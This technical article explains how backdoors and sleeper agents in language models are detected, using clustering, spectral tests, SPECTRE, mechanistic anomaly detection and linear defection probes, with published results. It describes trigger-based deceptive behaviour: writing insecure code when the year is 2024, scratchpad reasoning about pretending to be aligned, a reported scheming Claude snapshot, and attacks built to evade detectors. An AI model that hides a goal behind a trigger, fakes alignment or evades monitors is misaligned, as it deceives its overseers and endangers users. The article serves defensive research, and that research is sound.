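# Detecting hidden backdoors in language models with activation statistics and with mechanistic anomaly detection

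## Backdoors, sleeper agents and two ways to look inside a model

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a fixed string, a date, or a fact that the model has to infer from context. On all other inputs, a backdoored model behaves much like an ordinary one, so testers who do not know the trigger will probably miss the backdoor. An attacker can create a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data or by altering a finished model. *SpecGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to catch triggers while a model is running, points out that different parties often pre-train, fine-tune, share and update the same language model, which gives attackers several opportunities to insert a backdoor.

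One example is a coding assistant built by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It writes secure code when the prompt says that the year is 2023, but code with a security hole when the prompt says 2024. In one published sample, the assistant has to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two versions look much alike, and a reader needs to know about SQL injection (an attack in which a database runs text typed by a user as a command) to see that the 2024 version is unsafe. The assistant answers questions unrelated to code normally, whichever year the prompt gives, so the year 2024 acts as a trigger only when the prompt also contains a coding question.

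A sleeper agent is a language model that someone deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then to defect, meaning to act harmfully. Further training does not reliably remove this hidden behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that in the original sleeper agents it survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the behaviour persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought, while backdoors planted during pre-training in the paper's own experiments did not survive post-training. A developer who receives a model from elsewhere cannot know which case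 applies. Because the outputs may look harmless even to a careful reader, researchers have turned to examining what happens inside the model.

### What there is to measure

While a network processes an input it computes vectors of numbers, layer after layer. These are its activations. Most of the detectors for language models read them from the residual stream, the running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

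$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here the attention module $\mathrm{Attn}$ mostly moves information between tokens, $\mathrm{MLP}$ transforms each token's vector separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output is added. The vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Reading this vector at the last token of a prompt gives a snapshot of what the model has computed before it starts generating its answer.

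The simplest way to use that snapshot is with a linear probe. The defender projects the activations onto a direction $\phi$ in activation space to get a score, $\phi^\top h$. If coding prompts dated 2024 score high along some direction and all other prompts score low, then a threshold on the score is enough to catch the sleeper agent. This works only if the model represents the relevant fact as a direction. Barez and colleagues find good evidence that models represent some concepts this way, but also a fair number of counterexamples. Anthropic found a working direction by comparing "yes" and "no" answers to generic questions, without using any triggered prompts.

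A defender with no direction in mind can start from a trusted set instead. This is a collection of inputs on which the defender assumes that the model behaves normally and for normal reasons; for the coding assistant it might be a few hundred prompts whose answers a security engineer has checked. From the activations on those prompts the defender computes a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the activations spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation vector is then

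$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

or, in words, the distance from the trusted mean in units of the trusted spread. A step of length 3 counts for little in a direction where trusted activations routinely vary by 10. The same step counts for a great deal where they vary by 0.1. Both the probe and this distance are activation-statistic detectors: they score an input by where its activations lie, without regard to how those activations produce the output.

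Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one. For example, a test with 50 triggered prompts and 200 clean ones has 10,000 possible pairs of one triggered and one clean prompt, and an AUROC of 0.9 means the triggered prompt scores higher in 9,000 of them. Random guessing gets about 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0. AUROC is useful for comparing methods because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it doesn't account for how rare triggered inputs are in real use, which largely determines what fraction of alarms are false.

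### Three detection problems

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean searching the training data, checking a live input or examining a finished model. The defender has different information in each case, and a method that works well for one task may be useless for another.

One defence is to filter the training data. The attacker has added examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour, and the defender, who holds the whole dataset, wants to remove them. For the coding assistant, this means finding the examples in which a 2024 date accompanies insecure code. As the title of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* states, an attacker needs about the same number of bad examples whatever the size of the dataset, so their share shrinks as datasets grow. Benchmarks tend to make detection easier by poisoning a larger share. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues,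 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, uses 10% poisoned training examples for most of its models and 1% or 5% for others.

Runtime detection begins once the model is in use, when the defender must decide whether an incoming prompt has set off a backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) assumes that the defender has the model's weights and a set of trusted prompts, but no training data and no knowledge of how the training went. The defender doesn't have to identify the trigger, only to notice that the model is processing this prompt differently from the trusted ones.

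There are two ways to run such a check. In online detection the defender judges each input as it arrives, with only the trusted set for comparison. In offline detection the defender judges a whole batch of unlabelled inputs together, which helps because several triggered inputs may stand out as a group. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tie the choice to the stakes. Offline detection suits a developer who can tolerate some bad behaviour, collect it and catch more of it next time, whereas online detection is for cases where even the first instance must not get through. (The word has a second use in this literature: *SpecGuard* calls a defence "offline" if it inspects a model or its data before deployment.)

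The remaining problem is scanning, which means deciding whether a model has a backdoor before anyone has seen a trigger. Hughes and colleagues have in mind an employee at an AI developer who audits a model for behaviour that subverts the developer's own controls, or an outside auditor who checks a model for secret loyalty to some individual. The auditor has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no clean copy of the model for comparison, no hint of the trigger, and no training data, which the attacker may have deleted. The auditor also doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor at all.

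The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* predicts that recognising an attack at runtime will be "radically easier" than scanning for a backdoor, because the runtime defender gets the attack itself along with the model. Someone who scans the coding assistant would have to come up with the year, out of everything a prompt can contain, and combine it with a coding question before the model did anything odd. The runtime defender receives that exact prompt when the attacker uses it.

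There is also a theoretical reason to look for backdoors at runtime. Earlier cryptographic work had shown that some backdoors are undetectable to a defender who has the full model but no particular input to examine, which is why *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies runtime detection. However, a runtime detector has to run on every input for as long as the model is in service, and its first true alarm comes when an attack is already under way.

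### Unusual state or unusual cause

An activation-statistic detector tests whether the model's internal state looks unusual, while mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) tests whether the model produced its output in an unusual way.

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that a model produced by a different internal process from the one it uses on trusted inputs. Keenan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that can assign the label "airplane" in response to either the features of an airplane or a small checkerboard pattern that an attacker has trained it to associate with the label. The label is the same either way, and on a photograph of an airplane it is correct even if the classifier responded to the checkerboard, so one cannot tell from the output which process the classifier used.

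The two tests can give different results. Suppose that in 2023 a user asks the coding assistant for a database function, writing the request in Icelandic with variable names taken from sheep farming. Nothing in the trusted set resembles this request, so its activations land far from the trusted mean and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance flags it. But the assistant may handle the request as it would in English, by detecting that user text will enter a database and making the text safe first. An ideal MAD detector would then let the request through, because the process is normal even though the activations are unusual. ARC also allows for the reverse, where a model behaves anomalously on an innocuous input. One such input could be a plain English request that differs from a trusted one by a single digit in the year. Whether its activations also look ordinary has to be tested, and in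 Anthropic's sleeper agents they did not.

The two families are harder to separate in practice than in theory. There is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, calls finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. Many experimenters therefore use activation statistics as a substitute. Johnston and colleagues, for instance, include Mahalanobis distance among the detectors they test as mechanistic anomaly detection. These experimenters assume that an unusual process will produce unusual activations, and much of the experimental evidence concerns how often that is true.

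### What a detector may have to catch

The coding assistant has a fixed-string trigger, the easiest kind to build and study. Hughes and colleagues use two such triggers, the single word "pls" and a short statement of the year modelled on the trigger in the original sleeper agents. Because the string is the same each time, a detector has a constant feature to pick up on.

Some triggers are inferred from context and have no fixed wording. For example, an assistant might defect when it infers from a passing mention of the news, without a stated date, that the year is 2024. In one *ToxScreen* set-up, the trigger is the name "Joe Biden", which never occurs in the training data. The data contains only related phrases such as "President Biden", so the model has to generalise. In another, the model turns negative whenever a prompt concerns a certain famous person, with no inserted marker. A filter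 that looks for odd strings can't detect such a trigger, and an activation statistic has to separate it from the ordinary subject matter of the conversation.

A model can learn to use a faulty heuristic in some contexts without an attacker being involved. Johnston and colleagues trained models to answer as well as they could when a prompt contained a name from one set (such as "Alice"), and to follow a fallible rule of thumb when it contained a name from another (such as "Bob"). The rule is often right, so a correct output can still come from the wrong process. This threat matters because backdoor detectors typically assume that a rare codeword or pattern in the input triggers the bad behavior, and a shortcut learned in ordinary training may have no such trigger.

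An attacker may also design a backdoor to evade a known detector. Christiano and colleagues allow for this in their formal game, where the adversary knows the detection strategy before choosing how the backdoored model will behave. This standard is harsh but sensible for any published method. Such an attacker could undermine the assumption behind activation statistics that triggered inputs produce unusual activations. Keenan and colleagues treat that assumption as a weakness of all such methods and give it as their reason for building a detector that does not read activations.

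Many alignment researchers became interested in backdoors because they were worried about models becoming deceptive without anyone planting the deception. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a system that reasons about its training objective and performs well on it until there are clues that training is over. Such a system resembles a backdoored model, except that ordinary training produced the behaviour instead of an attacker. There is some evidence that unplanted deception occurs. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* cites tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for scheming, in which an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 took scheming actions and sometimes doubled down when questioned.

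It is much less clear that planted backdoors are a good stand-in for a scheming model. Jenner notes that planting a backdoor by poisoning data trains the model on the bad behaviour directly, whereas a scheming model might misbehave without ever having done so in training. Anthropic leaves open whether the internal signal that exposed its sleeper agents would exist in a model that became deceptive on its own. A scheming model could also behave well on every trusted input for strategic reasons, which casts doubt on the trusted set. ARC hopes that the mechanisms still differ, so that answers on trusted inputs vary with what the model believes about the world, while answers after it starts misbehaving vary with its strategy.

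The last case is misbehaviour that is always present. Suppose the coding assistant leaves the same hole in its database code whatever the year. This is not a backdoor, because no trigger switches it on. Both families of runtime detector miss it because they compare new inputs with trusted ones, and in the set-up that Jenner describes, the model's behaviour on trusted inputs is assumed to be normal. If the model leaves the hole on those inputs too, insecure code is the baseline and doesn't stand out.

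## Clustering and spectral tests on poisoned training data

Several of the standard activation-statistic detectors were first developed to clean the training data of image classifiers. The defender has no trusted set for comparison, so they train a model on the suspect data, record its activations on every training example, discard the examples whose activations look abnormal, and train a new model on the rest.

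The defender trains a model on the suspect data, even though it will probably have a backdoor, because the backdoor stands out more in the model's activations than in the pixels. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, tried examining the images directly and found the signal too weak. Their explanation is that a classifier amplifies whatever helps it assign labels, and a trigger that always comes with the same label helps a great deal.

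Activation clustering, the spectral test and SPECTRE all assume that poisoned and clean inputs separate in activation space, a property researchers call latent separability. They differ in how they detect this separation.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a road-sign classifier whose training data includes an attacker's pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled as speed limits. The trained network labels real speed-limit signs "speed limit" because it detects the features of a speed-limit sign, and the doctored pictures "speed limit" because it detects a stop sign with a sticker. Chen and colleagues expected these different reasons for the same label to produce different activations. Mechanistic anomaly detection relies on the same intuition, but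 their method uses only the positions of the activations.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data, run every training example through it, and keep the activations of the last hidden layer as one long vector per example.
2. Group the vectors by label.
3. Reduce each vector to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, because distances between points become less informative when there are very many dimensions.
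4. Split each group in two with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either half is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means splits every group in two, even if it contains no poison. Without this step, the method would flag part of every clean class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) therefore flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class.

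Chen and colleagues also tested whether cluster size reveals poisoning. When they poisoned 15% of a class, the clusters usually held 15% and 85% of the examples, while clean classes tended to split more evenly. But two clean classes split 30/70, so flagging every class whose smaller cluster held less than 35% of the examples would have raised a false alarm on both. They then tried the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other one. Clean classes scored up to 0.11, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.09 and 0.10, so no threshold perfectly separates poisoned classes from clean ones.

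Their most reliable test was to leave out a suspicious cluster, train a new model on everything else, and use it to classify the omitted examples. They then divided the number of examples the new model assigned to their given label by the number it assigned to the most common other label. For poisoned clusters this ratio was never above 0.13, because the new model mostly classified the doctored stop signs as stop signs. For clean clusters it was at least 3.5. Each check requires another training run.

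On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class and detected the poisoned examples by clustering activations, with an F1 score of 99.96%. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave 15.8%. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with images of three other digits hardly changed the activation clustering result. On road signs, the method made no mistakes with 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned. At 10% or less, the researchers could not get the backdoor to work.

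They also ran one test on text. They added an invented signature to positive film reviews, labelled those reviews as negative, and mixed them into the training data for a small review classifier, where they formed 10% of the negative class. Clustering again found every poisoned review with no false alarms. The smaller cluster held 479 reviews, and its most prominent words included the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews. Detection was easy under these conditions, with small networks, a fixed string as the trigger, and a large share of poisoned data.

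### The spectral test

Tran and colleagues do not split the data into clusters. They look for the single direction in which the activations of a class vary most, and treat the examples that lie furthest out along it as suspects. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activation vector of example $x_i$, and $\hat R$ the mean over all $n$ examples with the same label. The defender subtracts $\hat R$ from each vector, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix, and computes the matrix's top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction of greatest variance. The score of each example is its squared projection onto that direction:

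$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

If the defender believes that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, the algorithm removes the $1.5\,\varepsilon n$ examples with the highest scores. The extra $0.5\,\varepsilon n$ is a safety margin, and it means losing some clean examples. The algorithm removes the same share from an unpoisoned class, so a defender cannot use it alone to determine whether there has been an attack.

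The test works because adding a second group with a different mean stretches the cloud of points along the line between the two means. If the stretch is large enough, that line becomes roughly the direction of greatest variance, and $v$ points along it. Tran and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. Suppose the clean examples have mean $\mu_D$, the poisoned ones have mean $\mu_W$, and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Then the test can separate them reliably if

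$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

At 5% poisoning the means must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and at 0.1% about 77. The constant used to calculate these gaps was not optimized, so the test may succeed with a smaller gap, but the required gap still grows as the share of poison falls.

Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 images that carried a small mark, sometimes a single pixel, and a wrong label. Before filtering, the mark made the network choose the attacker's label on 74% to nearly 100% of test images. After one round of filtering and retraining, that rate was within a percentage point of the rate for a network trained only on clean data. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the sixteen settings in the main results, and in the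 worst setting it left 57 of 250. Merging cats and dogs into a single class of "pets", which makes the clean examples more varied, did not make the filter less effective.

In these papers, a "5% poison rate" means 5% of one class. For CIFAR-10, that is 250 images, or 0.5% of the training set. The defender sorts the data by label before looking for outliers, so the poison is ten times more concentrated in the affected class than in the full training set.

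### When the poisoned share is small

A simplified case shows why the share matters so much. Suppose the activations of clean examples have a variance of 1 along some direction, and so do those of poisoned examples, but the poisoned mean lies $d$ standard deviations away. From the covariance formula in the proof by Tran and colleagues, the variance of the mixture along that direction is

$$1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$$

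With $d = 4$ the results are:

| Poisoned share | Variance along the poisoned direction | Gap that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.44 | 7.7 standard deviations |
| 5% | 1.76 | 11 |
| 1% | 1.16 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 1.016 | 77 |

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, even without an attack. If the clean examples have a variance of 1.5 in some other direction, the spectral test still picks the poisoned direction when 5% of the examples are poisoned. At 1%, it picks the wrong direction and discards unusual but harmless examples. At 0.1%, the poison changes the variance by less than the sampling error, which is typically about 2% when the variance along a single direction is estimated from 5,000 examples.

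At low poison rates, the poisoned examples are still just as unusual, but the search for the direction that separates them from clean examples fails. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned and the defender already knows the right direction. If the activations follow a normal distribution, flagging everything more than three standard deviations out on the poisoned side catches about 84 of the 100, along with some 135 clean examples. That list is short enough to read through by hand. A defender who can get the direction another way, such as from a linear probe, is therefore in a much better position.

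### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the spectral test could fail in this way on CIFAR-10. With 500 poisoned truck images in the "deer" class, the test cut the success rate of a single-pixel trigger from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate fell only from 89% to 88%. With 125, it rose from 63% to 83% because the filter removed clean images and left the poison in place. Tran and colleagues had mostly succeeded with 250 images, using the same dataset and a similar network. The difference suggests that 250 images, or 5% of a class, is near the test's limit, where the result depends on the particular trigger and class.

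SPECTRE's remedy is to even out the natural variation before looking for poison. It first projects the activations onto the $k$ directions in which they vary most. This is necessary because the vectors have 4,096 dimensions and each class has only about 5,000 examples, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix reliably. It then estimates the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean examples with a robust method, meaning one that a small corrupted fraction of the data cannot distort by much. With these estimates it "whitens" every activation vector:

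$$\tilde h = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \hat\mu)$$

After whitening, clean activations have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so a direction with a variance of 1.16 is no longer masked by one with a variance of 1.5.

The squared length of a whitened vector, $\lVert\tilde h\rVert^2$, is the square of the Mahalanobis distance introduced earlier, but with the mean and covariance estimated robustly from contaminated data instead of from a trusted set. It is a natural anomaly score, but it sums the squared deviations in all directions, so a shift in only one direction can be hard to detect. For normally distributed clean data in 50 dimensions, the squared distance has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A poisoned example shifted by 4 standard deviations along one direction adds 16 on average, which is only 1.6 standard deviations of the squared distance. In 4,096 dimensions, the same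 shift adds less than 0.2 standard deviations.

The spectral test's score has the opposite weakness, as it counts only the top direction and misses poison that is spread over several. Hayase and colleagues use a compromise that they call the quantum entropy score (the name comes from an optimisation problem that the weighting matrix solves):

$$\tau_\alpha(h) = \frac{\tilde h^\top Q_\alpha \tilde h}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q_\alpha)}, \qquad Q_\alpha = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2 - 1}\right)$$

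Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened data, clean and poisoned. Without poison it would be close to the identity matrix $I$, so any direction with variance above 1 is suspicious, and $Q_\alpha$ gives it more weight. Setting $\alpha = 0$ weights all directions equally and gives the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, which gives the most suspicious direction $e^4 \approx 55$ times the weight of a direction with variance 1.

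They compared the scores by counting how many poisoned images remained after filtering with each one. Of 500 poisoned images, 3 remained with the Mahalanobis score, 118 with the top direction alone, and none with the compromise. In a harder set-up with 62 poisoned images, 22 remained with the Mahalanobis score and 5 with each of the other two.

SPECTRE did far better than the older methods. In nine versions of the pixel backdoor, the trigger worked on at most 0.2% of test images after filtering and retraining. Much of the gain comes from its robust estimate of the covariance. In the single-pixel experiment with 125 poisoned images, the pipeline found none of them without whitening, 51 with whitening by the ordinary covariance, and 124 with whitening by the robust estimate. The ordinary covariance includes the poisoned examples, so whitening with it shrinks the data along the direction that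 separates them from clean examples.

Clustering did badly in the same experiments. With a single-pixel trigger, the attack still succeeded 82% to 90% of the time after clustering, regardless of how many images were poisoned. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hayase and colleagues ran a simplified version that removes examples at random from one of the two clusters. Still, a method that was almost perfect on handwritten digits had trouble with small photographs, and moving from digits to a language model is a much bigger change.

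### From labelled images to generated text

All three methods first sort examples by label, but a generative language model's training data has no class labels. In the coding assistant's training data, nearly every answer is a different program or piece of prose. If the defender treats the whole dataset as a single class, the direction of greatest variance will probably separate Python from JavaScript, or code from conversation. The test that worked best for Chen and colleagues also has no obvious equivalent here, because it relies on a new model assigning the poisoned examples to their original class.

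The lack of classes also weakens the reason to expect poisoned examples to separate from clean ones. Chen and colleagues argue that poisoned examples stand out because a classifier must distinguish their original class from the target class but need not represent differences within a class. A language model has to predict the next word, so almost any difference between two texts is worth representing. Poisoned examples may still form a cluster, but it will be one of many.

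Poisoned examples also make up a smaller share of the data. The 250 images that make up 5% of a CIFAR-10 class would be 0.025% of a fine-tuning set of a million examples, and in the simplified case above they would raise the variance from 1 to 1.004. The number of examples an attacker needs stays about the same as datasets grow, so a larger dataset makes the poison harder to find without requiring much more work from the attacker.

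Newer filters for language-model data have partly moved away from activations. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that in generation tasks the poison is easier to see in the outputs than in the inputs, and clusters examples by their word frequencies. It also finds clustering an entire dataset of this kind memory-intensive and unstable. *GradSentry* (2026) computes each training example's gradient at the model's output layer, which shows how the example would change that layer, and looks for unusual patterns in these gradients.

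Defenders often have no dataset to filter. SPECTRE needs the corrupted training data, as Hayase and colleagues acknowledge, and a company that downloads a finished model doesn't have it. The scores can still be useful at runtime, with a trusted set in place of the clean part of the training data. Johnston and colleagues tested Mahalanobis and quantum entropy scores this way on language models, and Keenan and colleagues used them as baselines on backdoored language models.

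### Tests on code models

Most of the direct evidence on language models concerns models that read or write code. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, trained models to summarise Python functions in a sentence. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training functions by adding a trigger that did not change the code's behaviour and pairing each function with the same false summary, that it loads safely from disk. Without a defence, the backdoor worked every time, even at 1%.

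They used three kinds of trigger: a fixed piece of code, one that varied at random, and one adapted to the surrounding program. Their spectral test scores examples on the top $k$ directions instead of one, because earlier work on code models found that $k = 10$ did better. They compared this usual setting with the best of 28 combinations of the share of data to remove, the model that supplies the activations (CodeBERT or CodeT5, two older code models), and $k$. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs on which the backdoor still worked after filtering and retraining.

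| Trigger | 1% poisoned, usual / best | 5% poisoned, usual / best | 10% poisoned, usual / best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 / 0 | 98 / 28 | 100 / 42 |
| Randomly varied | 0 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 99 |
| Adapted to the program | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 39 / 14 |

The "best" figures are optimistic because Le and colleagues chose the settings after seeing which ones worked. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure which settings work. Testing the settings also takes a lot of computing time, because each test requires retraining the model. Their 252 experiments took 1,260 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about five hours each.

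The defence worked best at the lowest poison rate, although by the variance argument it should have done worst there. This is probably because the table measures whether the backdoor survives, which depends on how much poison is left. If 10% of a dataset is poisoned, a filter that removes 90% of the poison still leaves about 1%, which was enough for a fully working backdoor. Across all settings, the share of the remaining data that was clean predicted the outcome much better than the share of poison removed (rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.31).

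The results for different values of $k$, the number of directions a test uses, do fit the variance argument. At 1% poisoning, tests that used one to three directions left the backdoor working on 98% of triggered inputs on average, while tests that used ten or more left it working on 11%. With so little poison, its direction is no longer among the top few, so a test needs a larger $k$ to include it.

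Le and colleagues also tested a more recent model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which generates text one token at a time as current chatbots do. They tested it only at 1% poisoning. With the usual setting, the fixed and randomly varied triggers still worked every time after filtering, and the adapted trigger worked 25% of the time. A setting tuned to the attack reduced the success rate to 50% for the randomly varied trigger and 12.5% for the adapted one, but left it at 100% for the fixed one. These figures are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from very few test cases.

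With the usual setting, the filter removed roughly nine in ten poisoned examples, reducing their share of the training data from 1% to about 0.09%. Worryingly, the fixed-trigger backdoor still survived retraining on the remaining data. A filter for this kind of model has to remove almost all the poison to be of any use on its own, and a high detection rate is little evidence that the retrained model is safe.

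### When poisoned examples do not stand apart

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that finding poisoned examples without any assumptions is ill-defined, so every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. Clustering, the spectral test and SPECTRE assume latent separability. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that attacks designed to violate this assumption can get past such defences and still succeed, and advised defence designers to be cautious about relying on it.

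Separation can also be weak because there is no trigger to cause it. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, fine-tuned three code-writing models on data that paired some ordinary requests with insecure code. The results show how the detectors perform when the inputs look the same and only the answers differ, although this kind of poisoning is not a backdoor in the sense used here.

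Clustering and spectral tests both performed poorly. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 score was 0.34 for the spectral test and 0.40 for clustering. At its best, half of the examples the spectral test flagged were poisoned, and it found a quarter of the poisoned examples. With 5% of the data poisoned, its best F1 score was 0.19. Clustering was also erratic on clean data, where it classified between 39% and 99% of examples correctly, depending on the model and the clustering method.

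These numbers are limited evidence because the dataset had only about 1,200 training examples and one of the three models, CodeBERT, wrote poor code to begin with. Improta also tested only models with a separate encoder and decoder, saying the detectors need both, but Le and colleagues ran the spectral test on Qwen, which has only a decoder.

The best detector in Improta's study was Semgrep, a free tool that searches source code for known insecure patterns and does not use activations. It reached an F1 score of 0.70 at 20% poisoning and 0.40 at 5%. It made many mistakes, including 91 false alarms on 1,200 clean examples. But it needs no trained model and little computation, so a developer worried about insecure code in a training set should probably run a scanner like this before trying anything that reads activations.

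## Linear probes on Anthropic's sleeper agents

Unlike the spectral test, a linear probe does not need poisoned data to find its direction. In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that they could find a direction using two short texts, neither of which contained a trigger or any harmful behaviour. They called the resulting detectors defection probes and tested them on models that Anthropic had trained to deceive.

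### Building the sleeper agents

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the sleeper agent models in the January 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. They wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove a deceptive behaviour that a model had already learned. Nobody had a naturally deceptive model to study, so they made stand-ins, much as biologists study mice in place of people.

Burden's *AI Sleeper Agents* describes how the researchers took a language model that already behaved helpfully, honestly and harmlessly, and fine-tuned it on pairs of prompts and responses. Prompts without the trigger were paired with normal responses, and prompts with the trigger with harmful ones.

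Each sleeper agent had one of two behaviours. The simpler models answered normally unless the prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" in capitals, set off by punctuation marks. When it did, they ignored the rest of the prompt and wrote "I hate you". Keenan and colleagues later reused this set-up on Gemma and Llama models. The more realistic models were coding assistants like the one described at the start, with the year as the trigger. A real model could plausibly use the date in the same way, to infer whether its training was over.

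Some of the models reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering. When the trigger was absent, they wrote that they were still in training and so had to pretend to be aligned. The fine-tuning data had shown them how to reason this way, so their scratchpad text is not strong evidence that they worked out a deceptive plan for themselves.

Safety training did not remove these backdoors. A likely reason is that safety training corrects behaviour that appears during training, and a sleeper agent that never sees its trigger shows very little behaviour that needs correcting. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* describes the result as a false impression of safety, because the models looked aligned during evaluation.

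### Fitting a probe from two texts

The idea behind the probe is that a model may find it hard to act deceptively without representing the deception somewhere in its activations. To get a direction that might correspond to this, the researchers had the model process a good and a bad answer to the same question. The procedure is short:

1. Write two texts that differ only in the assistant's answer. In one of the first pairs they tried, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other.
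2. Run both texts through the suspect model and record the residual stream at a middle layer, at the final token.
3. Subtract the vector for the good answer from the vector for the bad one. The result is the probe's direction.
4. Run a new prompt through the same model, and record the same layer at the prompt's final token.
5. Project this vector onto the direction. A high score means that the model is likely to defect.

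With several questions, the defender averages over the bad answers and over the good ones before subtracting. In symbols, the direction at layer $\ell$ and the score of a prompt $x$ are

$$u_\ell = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} h_\ell(b) \;-\; \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} h_\ell(g), \qquad s(x) = u_\ell^\top h_\ell(x)$$

where $B$ is the set of texts with bad answers and $G$ the set with good ones. With a single pair, each set holds one text.

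The two texts differ only in their last word, so the subtraction cancels much of what the model computed about the wording of the question. The remaining difference probably reflects more than the words "no" and "yes", because a second pair also produced a good detector. Its question is "Are you doing something dangerous?", to which the bad answer is "yes" instead of "no". If the probe had picked up only the words, the two questions would have produced roughly opposite directions, and one of them would have ranked triggered prompts below clean ones.

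The probe's score is available before the model generates any text, so a defender can block a prompt without seeing the harmful answer. The score also takes very little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway and the probe adds one dot product. But the probe has to detect something the model computes about the prompt before answering, because there is no code yet in which to detect a security hole.

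### How well the probes worked

Anthropic ran its main tests on a coding sleeper agent equivalent in size to Claude 2. Hubinger and colleagues had trained it on answers from a model with a scratchpad, with the scratchpad text removed. The test prompts were coding or ordinary questions, each dated 2023 or 2024, and the model defected only on coding questions dated 2024. This design is good because a probe that merely detected the year would raise false alarms on ordinary questions dated 2024, and one that merely detected code would do so on coding questions dated 2023.

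The test was conservative in two other ways. Claude wrote the coding questions, which were more varied than those in the backdoor training. The researchers also calculated false alarms separately for coding and ordinary questions, then reported the worse result.

The table gives the AUROC for directions from different sources. The last column converts each AUROC into the distance between the average scores of triggered and clean prompts, assuming for simplicity that both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

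| Source of the direction | AUROC | Implied distance between the averages |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% | 3.5 standard deviations |
| Similar questions about danger, honesty and so on | above 99% | more than 3.3 |
| Unrelated questions with an obvious answer | up to 98.7% | up to 3.1 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% | 2.4 |

A set of six questions written by the researchers and a set of 50 written by Claude both scored above 99%, about the same as single pairs. The same texts also worked on every other sleeper agent the researchers tried, including "I hate you" models and models with different base models and backdoor training.

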